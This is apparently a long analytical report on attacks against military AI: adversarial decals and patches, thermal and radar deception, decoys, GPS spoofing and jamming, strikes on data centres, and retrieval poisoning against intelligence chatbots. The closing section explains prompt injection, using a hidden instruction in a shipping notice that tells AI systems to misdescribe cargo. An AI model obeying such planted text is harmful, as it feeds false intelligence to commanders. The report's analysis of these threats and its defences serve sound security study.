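An adversarial pattern designed to work in many pictures is less effective in each one than a pattern fitted to that picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss in simulated drone pictures of vehicles carrying a two-metre decal. Their main target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle or something else. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 pictures, the model lost the vehicle every time, and nearly half of the vehicle's pixels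 outside the decal were no longer labelled as vehicle. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures and removed only 3 per cent of the pixels outside the decal. Over the full set of test pictures, the single pattern succeeded in 12.7 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for a plain grey square.

Distance also makes the attack less effective. The decal had 256 coloured cells along each side, but at the simulated operating height one image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so about seven cells in a row blurred into a single pixel. With the camera almost directly overhead, the success rate fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell as the camera moved to one side, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

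The decals achieved even less against object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues compared each result with that of an ordinary decal of the same size and found that half to nine-tenths of the apparent success came from an object simply being there. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They measured how well it found and classified objects by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Digitally pasting an optimised patch onto the car roofs cut the score from 56 to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the pattern, but a random patch in the same place cut the score to 20, so covering the roof seems to explain about 36 of the 50 lost points. The detector's confidence supports their explanation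 better, since it fell by 73 per cent with the optimised patch and by 29 per cent with the random one. Few studies make the comparison with a random patch so prominent, and it changes how to read the results of those that don't.

Woo and Lee also tested strips laid on the ground around the car. In edited pictures, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, more than any other arrangement. Outdoors, the printed roof patches generally worked better. In a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patches reduced confidence by 66 to 80 per cent and the strips by 25 to 57 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The caption of their table of outdoor results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), by Du and colleagues,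 one of the first real-world demonstrations of such patches from the air. The measurements may therefore be several years old.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent the simulation had predicted. The trial therefore cannot show whether printing weakened the decal, and it does not show how a decal would perform on a full-sized vehicle outdoors.

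Patches are far more dangerous at close range. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour. When the pedestrian held a blank A4 sheet, the detector detected the person with confidence above 0.9. When the pedestrian had a printed pattern of the same size on the chest, the detector failed completely.

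### Heat and radar

A pattern that fools a colour camera may not fool other sensors. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that patterns for visible light change the colours a surface reflects, whereas a thermal camera records the radiation the surface emits, even in total darkness. To fool a thermal camera, an attacker therefore has to change the surface's temperature or its emissivity, which is how readily it gives off heat.

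Cold patches can work better than printed patterns, at least for hiding people. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes patches with smooth, curved outlines that break up the heat pattern a detector uses to recognise a pedestrian. In physical tests they succeeded 92.59 per cent of the time. Their large, smooth shapes should also survive blurring better than the fine texture of a printed decal. But all the tests were against pedestrian detectors, and a cold patch may do much less on a vehicle with a hot engine.

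Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radar echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud and smoke, but the pictures are hard for people to read, so they rely on software to interpret them. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that an attacker therefore has less need to make the deception look natural. Their attack uses corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. A computer chooses positions and orientations for the reflectors that should work even if the attacker does not know which direction the radar will view them from. Four reflectors fooled one recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time.

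That figure comes from a simulation in which the attacker knew the whole model. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on SAR recognition. Retraining the detector is also an easy defence against simple versions of the attack. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a reflector about a foot wide at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32, but it rose to 56 after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. Four reflectors in carefully chosen positions would probably be harder for a detector to learn than one in the middle.

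### Ordinary and adversarial camouflage

Camouflage that was not designed to fool a recognition model can still defeat it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, using only 24 pictures of each. Its performance dropped substantially on real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Nobody had optimised these coverings against the detector, but they hid the details it used to tell one tank from another.

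The team, mostly from TNO, then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. Retraining on these raised the score by 20.1 mAP points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but only 4.4 for multispectral camouflage. General-purpose image editors produced poor multispectral camouflage because their training data contained little of it, so the team had to adjust one of them with 14 pairs of examples. A defender can therefore prepare for camouflage it has never photographed on enemy vehicles if it knows roughly what the camouflage looks like.

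The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. Stein and colleagues therefore measured whether the detector could identify a vehicle, and their results do not show how well a net hides one from a drone. They also used only ordinary photographs, so they could not test whether the multispectral material conceals heat or radar echoes.

Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) criticises earlier adversarial patterns because they are conspicuous or need colours that are hard to produce in real pigments and cloth. Its method keeps a fixed woodland, urban or desert palette and moves only the points that determine where each coloured area lies. The resulting splinter patterns made several modern detectors less likely to detect people. *VFACamou* (2026) also aims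 to deceive both people and software, even as a drone changes its distance and viewpoint, and reports robust results against eight detectors. If such patterns work outdoors, an army could get some protection against AI for only the cost of changing the print on cloth it would buy anyway.

### Decoys and the exercise at Zhurihe

A decoy adds a false target and leaves the real one unchanged. Its builder needs to know what the real object looks like to the enemy's sensors but does not need the enemy's recognition model, since anything that closely resembles a gun should be classified as a gun.

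Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert in which a Red force used decoys against a Blue force with AI-assisted targeting. The Red commander had scattered decoy guns over the range, together with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue fired at them during a night strike on Red's artillery, and its firing gave away its own positions. When Blue started to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that it had already lost more than half of its fire units.

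The story shows that a decoy can do more than waste ammunition, but it is weak evidence about AI. Defense One does not report how many decoys there were or how the software scored them, and human gunners without software might have made the same mistake. The exercise also took place within an army that wants its troops to believe that deception works.

Decoys can work even against a fairly good detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 20 real guns and 80 decoys, and the detector accepts 90 per cent of the real guns and 50 per cent of the decoys. It marks 18 real guns and 40 decoys, so 31 per cent of its 58 detections are real. If the defender has 30 missiles and fires each at a different marked target chosen at random, it can expect to hit about nine real guns.

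The share of detections that are real can fall even if the detector works as well as it did in testing. With only 20 decoys, the same acceptance rates would give 18 true and 10 false detections, so 64 per cent would be real. By building 80 decoys, the opponent lowered that share to 31 per cent. A commander cannot judge how far to trust a mark on the screen from the two acceptance rates in a test report alone, because that also depends on how many decoys are out there. For even odds against 80 decoys, the defender would need a detector that accepted no more than 22.5 per cent of them.

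Having people check every mark would help, but they would have to examine 40 decoys to confirm 18 guns. Zhang and colleagues note that enough false alarms can exhaust the staff until they have to ignore the AI system.

Chinese companies already sell both camouflage and decoys. According to Defense One, Huaqin Technology markets multispectral camouflage, and JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable radar-vehicle decoys with remote-controlled moving parts. The table compares this equipment with the methods that depend on calculation. Its cost entries are judgements rather than measured prices.

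| Method | What the attacker must know | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital perturbation | The model or a good substitute | Little computing, but a break-in to reach the picture | High in the laboratory: accuracy fell from 73% to between 8% and 18% |
| Printed patch | The model or a substitute, and the likely distance and angle | Cheap to print, expensive to design and test | High within a few metres; from the air, often little better than a plain decal |
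| Multispectral camouflage | Which sensors the enemy uses | Special material for every vehicle | Lowers recognition without knowledge of the model; retraining recovered only 4.4 mAP points |
| Ordinary decoy | What the real object looks like to each sensor | From plywood to powered inflatables | Success in a Chinese exercise, without published rates |

### The dispute over hidden vehicles

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. They thought these attacks required too much knowledge and were hard to carry out, and that simpler methods were often cheaper and more effective.

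Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors on a Jeep, which a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They ran the video through three detection models, assuming the attacker knew the models' details. In edited images, the patches had cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they disrupted the models at low altitude, sometimes making them detect the vehicle as two objects, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly. The team thought a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much greater distances.

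They added that a patch which worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the software find a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This estimate treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the vehicle. Successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that fools the software in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

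The objection about knowledge of the model is weaker than it looks, since in the study's own experiment an attacker with no such knowledge did nearly as well as one who knew everything. The study's measured support for simpler methods comes mostly from audio tests. The accuracy of speaker-identification software fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent when the team added specially calculated noise, to 56 per cent with plain static, and to 32 per cent when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. But the calculated noise was at a disadvantage because it came from an attack on transcription software. The team did not test decoys and left deception for future work, so citing the study as proof that decoys beat adversarial patches goes beyond its evidence, though the claim may turn out to be right.

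Later work mostly supports RAND's findings on printed patches seen from above. Shrestha and colleagues found that the patches had little effect on detectors, and their decal lost most of its effect on segmentation at around 30 metres, which is close to RAND's 100 feet. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the limit depends on the camera and the size of the pattern.

But RAND's scenario was a search for a valuable target from far away. A drone that steers itself into a vehicle has to cross the last 30 metres, where patches work best, and it may have no human pilot to correct it if the camera loses the target. The results on thermal cameras also came after RAND's study, and they give an attacker a better chance than printed patterns did. RAND's judgement still looks sound for long-range surveillance in visible light, but it is much less secure for attack drones at close range. Even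 there, Bastian's remark that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings is a reason not to be alarmed.

### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues expected sensor fusion, which combines the evidence of several sensors, to reduce the danger further, since a printed patch does nothing to a radar. Suppose a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling a camera and a 30 per cent chance of fooling a radar. If the two errors are independent, it fools both 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. The general rule is

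P(fools both) = P(fools the camera) × P(fools the radar, given that it fools the camera)

The last term may be far higher than 30 per cent. A sheet of plywood fools neither sensor, while a full-sized dummy with a metal skin may fool both. If the same 30 per cent of decoys fool each sensor, then 30 per cent fool the pair, and adding the radar hasn't helped. Sensors that work on different physical principles can still make the same errors, because the person who builds the decoy can design it to fool both.

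Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single coloured pattern that deceived detectors combining visible and infrared images of cars. It worked most consistently when the camera was within 50 degrees of facing it. The method predicts how each colour will appear to an infrared camera. This presumably works because dark and light areas absorb different amounts of sunlight, so the effect should weaken at night. The pattern would still not affect radar.

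The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the system accepts a target only when both sensors agree, it rejects more decoys but misses more real vehicles. Suppose each sensor independently misses a camouflaged vehicle 30 per cent of the time. A system that requires both sensors to agree then misses 51 per cent of the vehicles (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A system that requires only one misses 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), but it accepts every decoy that fools either sensor. An opponent who uses camouflage and decoys together can exploit either rule.

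In the invented example with 20 guns and 80 decoys, adding a second, independent sensor with the same acceptance rates would leave about 16 real guns and 20 decoys under the stricter rule. The real share rises from 31 to 45 per cent, which is useful, but most of the marks are still false. If every decoy that passes the first sensor also passes the second, the stricter rule removes about two real guns and leaves all 40 decoys.

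Sensors can also fail together without enemy action. RAND's example is the Uber test car, equipped with lidar, radar and a camera, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, at least six times. Each change wiped the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues add that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. They recommend that fusion software track each object continuously, even when its classification changes. Uber made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

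The Forge recommends that armed forces use different, independent kinds of sensor, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. To check whether a camera and a radar, for example, fail independently, a tester would have to show both the same decoys and count how often they fail together, which cannot be worked out from their separate failure rates.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it. They choose θ to solve

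minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(f(x + δ, θ), c) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner part finds the small change to each training picture that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model to give the correct label anyway. If finding each change takes ten steps, every training step needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. Training this way also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, since the model has to give up patterns that are informative but easy to disturb.

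Other defences also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues tried shuffling the pixels before the model processed them, in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's normal accuracy by 20 per cent. They also considered keeping several models in reserve, each trained on a separate part of the data, so that the defender could replace a stolen one. Models trained on a third of the data each were weaker, and under a black-box attack they scored 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

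DARPA's GARD programme dealt with adversarial robustness, and Defense One lists it among the projects the United States could build on to counter Chinese deception. DARPA's partnership with Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology on secure AI, which Strom mentions, was probably part of the same effort.

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of changes that engineers include in it. Woo and Lee recommend training aerial detectors on patches in realistic positions, on and around the vehicle, because training against faint pixel changes may not protect against a printed sheet on a roof. Adversarial training against such changes does not cover decoys, because a dummy gun is a different object, not a small change to a picture of a real one. To make a model reject the dummy, engineers need either pictures of similar dummies to train on or a sensor that measures something the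 dummy lacks.

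## Degrading navigation, communications and computing power

Adversarial training does not help a system whose navigation, radio link or computers have failed. A drone that recognises every tank it sees can still miss its target if a navigation error takes it to the wrong place.

### What a navigation receiver gets

Most drones find their position with a satellite-navigation system such as GPS. Each satellite broadcasts a timed signal, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is always slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

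ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + c × b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ the satellite's position, p the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. The receiver needs at least four satellites, because p has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

Navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so their signals are weak when they arrive. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that a jammer overwhelms these signals with a stronger one, so the receiver can no longer work out its position. A spoofer transmits fake signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, speed or time. One common technique, meaconing, rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay. The delay adds the same amount to every distance the receiver measures.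 The receiver treats this extra distance as clock error and calculates roughly the position of the antenna that first picked up the signals.

A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can check whether the extra distances fit the position it has calculated. This check exposes one faulty satellite, but not a set of false signals that agree with each other. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models such an attack on a drone steered by a trained model. The attacker needs no access to the model. The false signals cause a large, steady shift in position, unlike the small calculated changes used in adversarial training, so a model that withstands one may still fail against the other.

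Signal strength can reveal GPS spoofing. Real satellites lie in different parts of the sky, so turning the antenna should strengthen some signals and weaken others. Signals from a single spoofing transmitter all come from one direction, so they should not show this pattern. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a low-cost test that looks for violations of the pattern and needs no special antenna.

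Spoofing and jamming are now widespread around Ukraine, the Baltic countries and Poland, but the most famous case of a spoofed military drone is poorly documented. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models* repeats the claim that Iran used spoofing to make a US drone land on Iranian territory in 2011, citing only a website's list of the top ten spoofing events.

### Inertial and visual navigation

An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to track movement from a known starting point. Radio jamming does not affect the unit, but its errors accumulate. A constant error of *a* in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. For example, an error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put a drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

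Most commercial small drones either depend entirely on GPS or lack inertial sensors good enough for a long flight without it, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026). When they lose GPS, they usually follow a fixed rule to hover or return home. A drone that hovers inside the jammed area may stay there until its battery runs out.

Spoofing can be worse than jamming because it doesn't trigger a switch to the backup system. In aircraft that give GPS priority, false positions can also corrupt the inertial system and disrupt the software that combines sensor data, as *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* describes. The backup may then be wrong by the time the crew needs it.

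Cameras provide another reference. In visual odometry, software tracks ground features from one frame to the next and calculates the drone's movement from their shifts. These estimates also drift, since each builds on the last. Matching the camera image to a stored satellite map gives an absolute position and removes the accumulated error, as long as the ground still looks like the map.

An industry representative described such map matching on some of Ukraine's long-range drones in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews. These drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide. Visual methods can be less effective at greater heights. The US company Skydio's system at first worked only below 30 metres because its cameras found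 too few distinct features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

Drones that fly together can compare positions, but *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) demonstrates a gap in this defence. If a spoofer shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount d, the apparent separation of drones i and j does not change:

(pᵢ + d) − (pⱼ + d) = pᵢ − pⱼ

The whole swarm can drift off course while every comparison between its members looks normal. The study's remedy is to give some drones an independent absolute reference and use them to correct the others. In a simulation of eight drones, this cut the error of the drones without their own reference from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres. The references can drift too, so the method cannot detect spoofed shifts below a certain size.

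### Lost links and the move to onboard autonomy

A pilot who steers a drone by video needs one radio link for the picture and another for the commands. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable objects within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also cut the links. By late 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, jammers that had once protected only the most valuable equipment were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the strike rate of most units with first-person-view drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent.

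Engineers responded by adding a small onboard computer to control the last part of the flight. The pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch to lock on, and the computer then tracks the target and steers towards it. After that, the drone can finish the attack even if a jammer cuts its link to the pilot. One Ukrainian system can lock on from a kilometre away. To break the link before the pilot locks on, a small jammer with a radius of 250 metres would have to reach four times as far. In open air that takes about 16 times the power, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance.

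CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates rather than trial results, and some of the companies sell such systems. It is unclear whether the higher rate includes drones lost before they could lock on. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only a starting rate of 20 per cent; from 10 per cent, it would be seven- to eightfold. CSIS also gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30–50 per cent without the system, so their rate would rise by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Autonomous navigation plausibly improves the success rate, but the size of the improvement is not well established.

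In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reported that jamming was forcing pilots to rely on onboard AI. One pilot said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the AI. But the Institute for the Study of War (2025) stressed that people still had to identify targets and retrain the models for new conditions, and that the drones generally needed some communication with an operator.

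### Dependence on machine vision

The radio link was a weakness, but it also let a person correct mistakes. Without it, the drone depends mainly on its camera, and fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what optical and infrared sensors can detect. CSIS claims that onboard recognition counters decoys and camouflage, but also lists them among the things that confuse it. Both can be true if engineers keep retraining the models on recent images, but then the drone also depends on a steady supply of those images.

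Accuracy is another limit. The interviewees expected a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank but miss the part where a strike would destroy it. Jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone, which prevents the pilot from making small corrections.

A drone that steers itself may attack the wrong object when it fails, whereas one that loses its pilot usually crashes or misses. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert warns that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres alone could endanger friendly forces or civilians if an error occurs on the way. He therefore expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area.

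### Blinded sensors and full queues

Experts consulted for the Atlantic Council study considered blinding the sensors of reconnaissance platforms to be among the most likely attacks on military AI. A strong light aimed at a camera can turn much of the image white. The model can still process the image, but it detects no vehicles. Unless separate software checks image quality, the operator's display looks the same as it would over an empty field.

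Too many detections can be as harmful as none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a station can handle 200 detections a minute and receives 300. After ten minutes, 1,000 detections are waiting. A new one joins the end of the queue and waits five minutes (1,000 ÷ 200), during which a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres. If arrivals then fall to 150 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 50 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear, so ten minutes of flooding causes half an hour of delays.

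Handling the newest detections first would keep some results current, but the station would still process only two-thirds of them during the flood. If it chose at random, it would ignore a third of the real targets. If it chose the detections with the highest scores, a few convincing decoys could take the place of real targets.

An opponent who wants to overload a target-recognition system has to produce things that look like targets. A typical image-recognition model does about as much calculation on an empty picture as on a crowded one, but more detections mean more work for the software that links them into tracks and the people who check them. China's idea of a "soft kill" by electromagnetic noise should therefore work best when the noise creates false detections. Defense One reports that one Chinese company, Chengdu M&S Electronics, lists equipment that generates false target signals.

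### Strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which cites Bloomberg.

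AWS divides each region into availability zones (AZs), each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can spread their work across several zones. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. In April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Water from fire suppression had added to the damage. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

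None of these reports shows that a military AI system stopped working. A drone with its model on board can fly without a data centre, so strikes like these mainly threaten headquarters software and the retraining of models. The Atlantic Council's experts considered computing power less vulnerable than data, algorithms or people. Their study came out four weeks after the first strikes, but the workshop behind it presumably took place before them. Their ranking now looks optimistic for commercial cloud computing within range of an enemy's drones.

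### Whether AI adds a new kind of vulnerability

The Atlantic Council study claims that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are larger. The attacks described so far in this section mostly support this claim. Jammers, false signals, blinding lights and bombs all work against systems without AI, and the queue would fill just as fast if clerks ran the station. The consequences can be larger because a headquarters that relies on software to sort thousands of detections may no longer have the staff to sort them by hand.

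The claim is weaker for attacks on what a model has learned. Engineers can usually find and correct the faulty lines behind an ordinary software bug, but a trained model has no such lines, which is partly why TrojAI's researchers could not be sure of removing a backdoor without damaging the model. The study is inconsistent on this point, since it warns of attacks on "the AI model itself" and includes a scenario in which the rapid adoption of AI creates new vulnerabilities.

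Flares have misled heat-seeking missiles for decades, and a defender of the claim could point out that those missiles also steer by something the enemy controls. But engineers could predict from a simple seeker's design that a hotter object would attract it, whereas nobody can read from a model's parameters all the patterns that will mislead it. The model's flaw is therefore harder to predict and repair. This matters because the study's most plausible scenario relies on "disciplined cyber hygiene" and resilient power supplies to keep the risks manageable. Those measures protect databases and data centres, but they don't prevent a drone from steering itself into a decoy.

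### The price of redundancy and hardening

Backup sensors and shielding add weight, and the power a multicopter needs to hover rises with its weight to the power of 1.5. Adding 200 grams of equipment to a hypothetical two-kilogram quadcopter that can hover for 20 minutes raises the power it needs by about 15 per cent, excluding any power the equipment uses, and cuts the hover time to about 17 minutes.

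Protection is worth buying if it lowers the cost per hit, which is the drone's price divided by its success rate. A drone with a hypothetical price of $500 that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $3,330 per hit. CSIS reports that one Ukrainian company's guidance module costs around $50 to $100. At $100, the module would break even if it raised the success rate to 18 per cent, so it could be a good purchase even if the interviewees greatly exaggerated its effect. A $2,000 navigation unit on the same drone would have to raise the rate to 75 per cent to break even. In a swarm, fitting the navigation unit to only some of the drones would spread its cost.

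Hardening is easier to justify on a more expensive weapon. Russia has fitted its guided bombs with antennas that combine several receiving elements to suppress signals from a jammer's direction. An antenna with n elements can generally suppress at most n − 1 separate jammers. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, drawing on an investigation by Texty.org.ua, reports that Russia moved from four-element to 16-element antennas, which would raise the limit from three jammers to 15.

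The investigators used satellite images to compare two parts of the front. In 2025, bombs near Selidovo were 1.3 times as likely as random strikes to hit the tree belts where troops shelter. In 2026, near Malaya Tokmachka, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to about 3.5. Better antennas are a plausible cause, but the comparison involves different places as well as different years, and Russian crews may have aimed at the trees more often.

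Redundancy for data centres means paying for spare capacity far enough away to survive the same attack. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are considering dispersed sites and underground, blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project. The Atlantic Council also recommends dispersing data centres, but notes that NATO members would have to align their national laws on data. In Bahrain, customers who had relied on several zones within the country lost their data, while those with copies in another region still had theirs.

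## Misleading language models that support intelligence and command decisions

Language models can give a headquarters false answers even if their data centre survives an attack, because they work on text that other people wrote. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public and commercial material and answers questions about it. More than 1.3 million people have since used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

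Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. They blame this gap on the assumption that these systems leave human judgement intact because a person still makes the final decision. By then, the software has shaped which targets and options that person sees.

### From a question to a commander's decision

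Suppose an analyst asks such a system what a particular cargo ship is carrying. In a common design, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model together with the question.

To search by meaning, engineers use a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by

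s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the question and the passage. The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software gives the language model only the k passages with the highest scores.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants documents that the search will select. Despite its name, this is closer to evasion than to poisoning during training, because it changes only the input to a finished model. The attacker's passage has to get into the collection and then rank among the top k search results.

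Getting a planted passage retrieved is much easier on an obscure subject. Suppose the system retrieves the five passages that best match a question. If 40 genuine passages describe a famous port, a planted passage about the port has to outscore 36 of them. If only two genuine passages mention a ship, a planted passage about the ship only has to be among the three next best matches. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which searches find little reliable material, and intelligence questions about one ship or one depot will often fall into one.

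A planted document can also carry a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the text for a language model to follow. A well-written conventional program keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives its operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text, and training teaches it only imperfectly which parts to obey. A shipping notice could, for example, include an instruction to AI systems, in white letters on a white background, to describe the cargo as farm machinery. Engineers can label retrieved text as data, train the model to disregard commands inside it and screen documents for injections, but some may still work, so it is prudent not to let the model send messages or change records by itself.

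The model can also be wrong when no one has attacked it. It writes by predicting likely next words, so it may name a cargo that no passage mentions or merge passages about two different ships. These errors, called hallucinations, can look to the analyst exactly like the result of a planted document or an injection.

An investigator could distinguish a planted document, a prompt injection and a hallucination by reading the passages the system retrieved. A planted document contains the false claim, and an injection contains text addressed to the model. After a hallucination, no passage supports the answer. But this works only if the system saved the passages as they were when it retrieved them, since the owner of a web page can change it later. Each further step in passing the answer to the commander can remove more of the evidence.

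| Step | How a false claim can enter or survive | Evidence that can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Planted passages outscore genuine ones | The passages that ranked lower |
| Model's answer | The model repeats a planted claim, follows a hidden instruction or invents something | Which statement came from which passage |
| Analyst's reading | The analyst asks a leading question or accepts a fluent answer | The wording of the question and any doubts about the answer |
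| Formatted report | Software turns a tentative finding into a firm one | The chatbot's part in the work |
| Commander's decision | Staff assume that someone has already checked the report | The number of separate origins behind the claim |

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military and nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was wrong, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode. None of the published accounts alleges an adversarial attack.

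The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes a system that combined open sources with classified signals intelligence before it misidentified the cargo. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed this mixture to the chatbot. The difference would matter to an investigator because the software may have selected the evidence in the first account, while the analyst selected it in the second. Hindustan Times notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

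The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Commanders treated the report as accurate, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts. Armed personnel had prepared to board and military aircraft had taken off before officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

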